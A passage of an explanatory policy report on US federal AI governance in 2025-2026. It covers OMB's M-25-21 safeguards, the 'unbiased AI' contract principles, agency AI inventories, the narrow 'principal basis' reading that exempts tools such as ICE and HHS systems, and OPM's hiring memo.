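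How much that matters depends on what the government considers unlawful. Friedler and Selbst note that Trump rejected disparate impact in another 2025 order. Under that legal theory, a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because it harms one group more than another. Algorithms often discriminate this way without anyone intending it. An agency that followed the president's view could therefore find that its model produced very different results for different racial groups and still conclude it had no unlawful discrimination to correct.

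## How agencies applied the new rules and what CDT found wanting

CDT had already criticized the government's use of AI before OMB issued M-25-21. Its *U.S. Newsletter* (2025) of 4 March warned that moves by DOGE staff threatened Americans' personal data, "including through use of AI". Ten days later, *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) said that DOGE appeared to be using AI without transparency or other necessary safeguards. It also listed the misuse of AI for sweeping program reforms without proper process, expert input and review among the general risks of government AI.

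The word "appeared" was suitably cautious, because the evidence came largely from press reports and agencies disputed some of it. Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of DOGE* collects several of these reports. According to the Guardian, organizations that work with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned their staff that an AI tool was monitoring their calls and meetings with the agency. The EPA confirmed it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but denied using it for personnel decisions made with DOGE. CNN reported that DOGE was combining sensitive data from several agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration, to speed up deportations.

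OMB's rules would cover some of these uses. Both memos, for example, require safeguards for AI that serves as a principal basis for dismissing a federal employee. But outsiders could not tell whether the rules applied to DOGE's tools without knowing what the tools did, so CDT put transparency first.

In April 2025, the Department of Homeland Security and the IRS agreed to share tax data on people suspected of being undocumented. CDT's Anex-Ries told Axios that OMB's new memo had heightened protections for AI in immigration, but that these were "largely missing" from the agreement. He said the agreement appeared to be out of line with OMB's goals and obligations. According to Axios, the agreement required disclosure to the IRS Office of Safeguards when tax information was used for AI, but did not elaborate. Cody Venzke of the ACLU expected AI to help match records, which is risky when many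 people share a name. A Treasury spokesperson replied that the agreement set up a "clear and secure process" and had a basis in law.

Anex-Ries identified a real risk, but the missing protections did not prove that either agency had broken OMB's rules. OMB required safeguards for each high-impact use of AI, whether or not a data-sharing agreement mentioned them, and gave agencies until April 2026 to document them.

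### The retrospective of April 2026

On 22 April 2026, CDT published Anex-Ries's review of the first year under M-25-21, subtitled "accelerating usage with incomplete safeguards". In a post that day, CDT summed up the result as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" and said agencies were adopting AI rapidly, but often with fewer resources and under unclear requirements and ideological pressures. In a second post, CDT said reported uses had risen nearly 70% in a year, but inconsistent reporting, missing details and unclear risk classifications made it hard to assess the effects of those uses.

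Other groups had noticed some of the same problems. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors could struggle to follow AI guidance added to existing purchasing rules, particularly when deciding when during a purchase to assess the risks. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a few large agencies accounted for most federal AI use.

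### "Unbiased AI" as a condition of federal contracts

The ideological pressure came mainly through purchasing. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. On 11 December OMB's director explained in M-26-04 how to apply them (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas", and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

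Agencies must write both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. An agency can also request things such as the model's built-in instructions, its content filters and the results of tests for political bias. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

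The minimum paperwork is modest, since many developers already publish most of it. CDT was more worried about what officials could do with the vague principles behind it. It explained why in April 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed standard contract terms for AI. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) objected that "ideological neutrality" cannot be technically defined or measured. They also thought the principle was contradictory because GSA demanded neutral models while naming diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. That objection fits GSA's draft better than M-26-04, because OMB restated the principle there without naming any viewpoint.

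The groups also objected on safety grounds. GSA wanted a license to use each system for "any lawful Government purpose" and to bar systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. The groups feared these terms would force vendors to remove safeguards and drive responsible companies away from government work. They saw the terms as part of a wider campaign of political pressure, in which Trump had also told agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the possible use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

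GSA dropped the "all lawful purposes" provision in its next draft and added protections for government data, according to EPIC (2026). But it kept the two principles and proposed to test models against the government's own benchmarks. On 3 August, CDT, EPIC and two other groups asked GSA to remove the principles. GSA issued its clause about two months later, with some changes based on the public comments. Contracting officers could use it immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). M-26-04 still requires agencies to include the principles in their contracts, whatever the wording of GSA's clause.

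The two sets of rules also treat bias differently. M-26-04 lets an agency ask a vendor to show how its model answers matched pairs of political questions, but the same agency no longer has to compare a model's accuracy across racial groups under M-25-21.

### What the inventories show

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives the same growth rate as CDT, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%. The figures differ because Government Executive compared the new total with 1,757 uses in 2024, while CDT had cited 2,133 from the inventory OMB published in January 2025, which makes the increase 69%.

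Neither rate measures growth in actual use very well. NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425, and told FedScoop the increase was mainly because it had started including research projects. The totals also include uses that agencies were still developing or had already retired, and leave out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community.

About 12% of the uses were high-impact, compared with roughly 16% that were rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. The number of covered uses still rose, from around 340 to around 430, because the total grew. NASA's new entries explain part of the drop in share, since only one of its uses was high-impact. Without them, the share would still have fallen to 13 or 14%.

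Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table combines those findings with figures from FedScoop's other reports on the inventories.

| Agency | Uses reported for 2025 | High-impact share | Safeguards after the deadline |
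|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | More than 300 | 59% | Reported on all 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Justice | More than 300 | 36% | No public update in April |
| Homeland Security | More than 200 active | 23% | No public update until July |
| Health and Human Services | Nearly 450 | Under 1% (two uses) | No public update in April |
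| NASA | 425 | Under 1% (one use) | Independent review still unfinished |

The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended every AI use that did not meet the requirements. Other agencies reduced the number of uses that needed safeguards. The EPA stopped classifying a records management system as high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools. Those changes may well have been correct, because agencies rarely base decisions about people's rights on a general office assistant.

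Few agencies used waivers, which formally exempt them from a required practice. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. CDT had worried about waivers since 2023, but agencies had less reason to request them if they could classify a tool as outside the rules.

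Anex-Ries criticized agencies that missed the deadline. He told FedScoop that OMB had kept most of the practices from the Biden memo, so agencies had been working on them since March 2024. He called it "pretty concerning" that some were still struggling to report progress.

The delay mattered most at Homeland Security. One of its high-impact tools is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, agents began using it in May 2025. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) still had not finished an impact assessment, and it had no monitoring for privacy and civil liberties violations and no appeal process for people the app misidentified. M-25-21 allowed agencies to operate without these safeguards until April.

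When the department updated its inventory in July, it filled in most of the missing information on safeguards but made other changes that CDT found puzzling. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes a license plate reader that ICE began using in September 2025. ICE now listed it as a pilot and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices, so ICE might no longer have to finish the safeguards. ICE gave no reason for the change.

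Tom Bowman, a policy counsel at CDT, was most troubled by a mobile identity tool for travelers. Customs and Border Protection had described the tool's safeguards, but then decided that the tool was not high-impact and deleted the descriptions without explanation. Bowman told FedScoop that the Department of Homeland Security recorded less about a system as soon as it judged the risk to be lower. He gave the department credit for revising its inventory at all, and for a detailed entry on a translation tool used in immigration interviews. But that tool had been in use for a year before it appeared in the public inventory.

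### How a tool falls outside the safeguards

In most of these cases, the agency was late or its records were incomplete. The definition of high-impact AI leaves a larger gap, which an agency can use without missing a deadline or requesting a waiver.

When a tool has a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as law enforcement, an official asks whether the tool's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. If an employee makes the final decision, the official can conclude that the tool only informs it. The tool is then "presumed high-impact but determined not", and none of the minimum practices apply, however much the employee relies on the tool.

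Agencies across the government put 110 uses in this category. In January, Homeland Security listed 46 of its active uses in it, almost as many as the 51 it classified as high-impact. One was ELITE, a Palantir software tool that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE's output was limited to standardized address data and was not a principal basis for any decision. That reading of the definition is defensible, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home.

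The Department of Health and Human Services used the same argument for tools that deal with migrant children. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes a Palantir system that extracts details about parents from the notices border officials send when they separate a family. The department classified the system as safety-impacting in 2024, but decided in 2025 that it was "narrowly focused" on extracting data and was not a principal basis for decisions. A similar tool processes reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 the department wrote that a tool for these reports would recommend which ones to handle first, but it did not mention that function in its 2025 entry.

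Anex-Ries said the margin of error for a tool used on separated children was "extremely low". He asked whether the department had read the definition faithfully or opportunistically, and complained that its justification was only two sentences long. FedScoop could not establish that the department had misclassified anything, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. The contrast with Veterans Affairs is striking, but their different work may explain part of it, since Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system.

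Some AI tools are not even listed as presumed high-impact. For example, Health and Human Services plans to have AI do "the first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for nursing scholarships, where a low first score could plausibly end an application.

The problem predates Trump's memo. The Biden memo also used "principal basis", and according to Just Security, Homeland Security interpreted that standard narrowly too. But the Biden memo's broader presumption for listed uses left agencies less room for narrow interpretations. Friedler told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" doesn't make much technical sense, because people usually use AI as one part of a longer process. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover many trivial tools, such as a search function an examiner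 uses to find a file.

### The OPM memo on hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, recommended the narrow reading for hiring. Its director, Scott Kupor, told agencies that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer and analyze hiring data is generally not high-impact. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

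Suppose 300 people apply for a job, and a tool summarizes every application and recommends 20 candidates. Decisions about federal employment are on OMB's list, so the agency has to ask whether the tool's output is a principal basis for the hiring decision. OPM says it generally is not, provided that an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM acknowledges that human oversight does not by itself exempt a tool, but argues that the official's review and evaluation "supply the decision's own justification", so the decision no longer rests on the AI.

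This reasoning works reasonably well for the 20 recommended candidates if the official reads their applications, but it is much weaker for the other 280. If nobody opens their files, the tool's recommendation is the only reason for rejecting them, and it should count as a principal basis under OPM's test. Even with the 20, reading the summaries first may influence how the official judges the applications. Testing and monitoring could show how often that happens, but an agency that follows OPM's advice doesn't have to do either.

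Anex-Ries called the memo generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions for classifying their tools. But he found its treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of the wider problem. He said a tool that assesses and recommends candidates would "pretty logically" have a large bearing on who gets the job, yet would need none of the minimum practices. He stressed that agencies could use high-impact tools as long as they applied the safeguards, and OPM similarly reminded agencies in the memo that the high-impact label does not prohibit them from adopting a tool.

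ICE had taken the more cautious view that OPM wanted to discourage. In January 2026 it began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés and classified the tool as high-impact, though it had not yet finished the required tests. ICE had retired the tool by July. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé screener sent ICE recruits to field offices without training, but FedScoop could not tell whether that was the same tool.

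OPM's argument also depends on officials having time for an independent review. CDT and its partners warned in April that the government's capacity to buy and use AI responsibly was at an "all-time low", with fewer staff and tighter resources. In October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). That was one official at one department, but if hiring staff are under similar pressure, many will approve the tool's recommendations without the review that OPM uses to justify exempting the tool.
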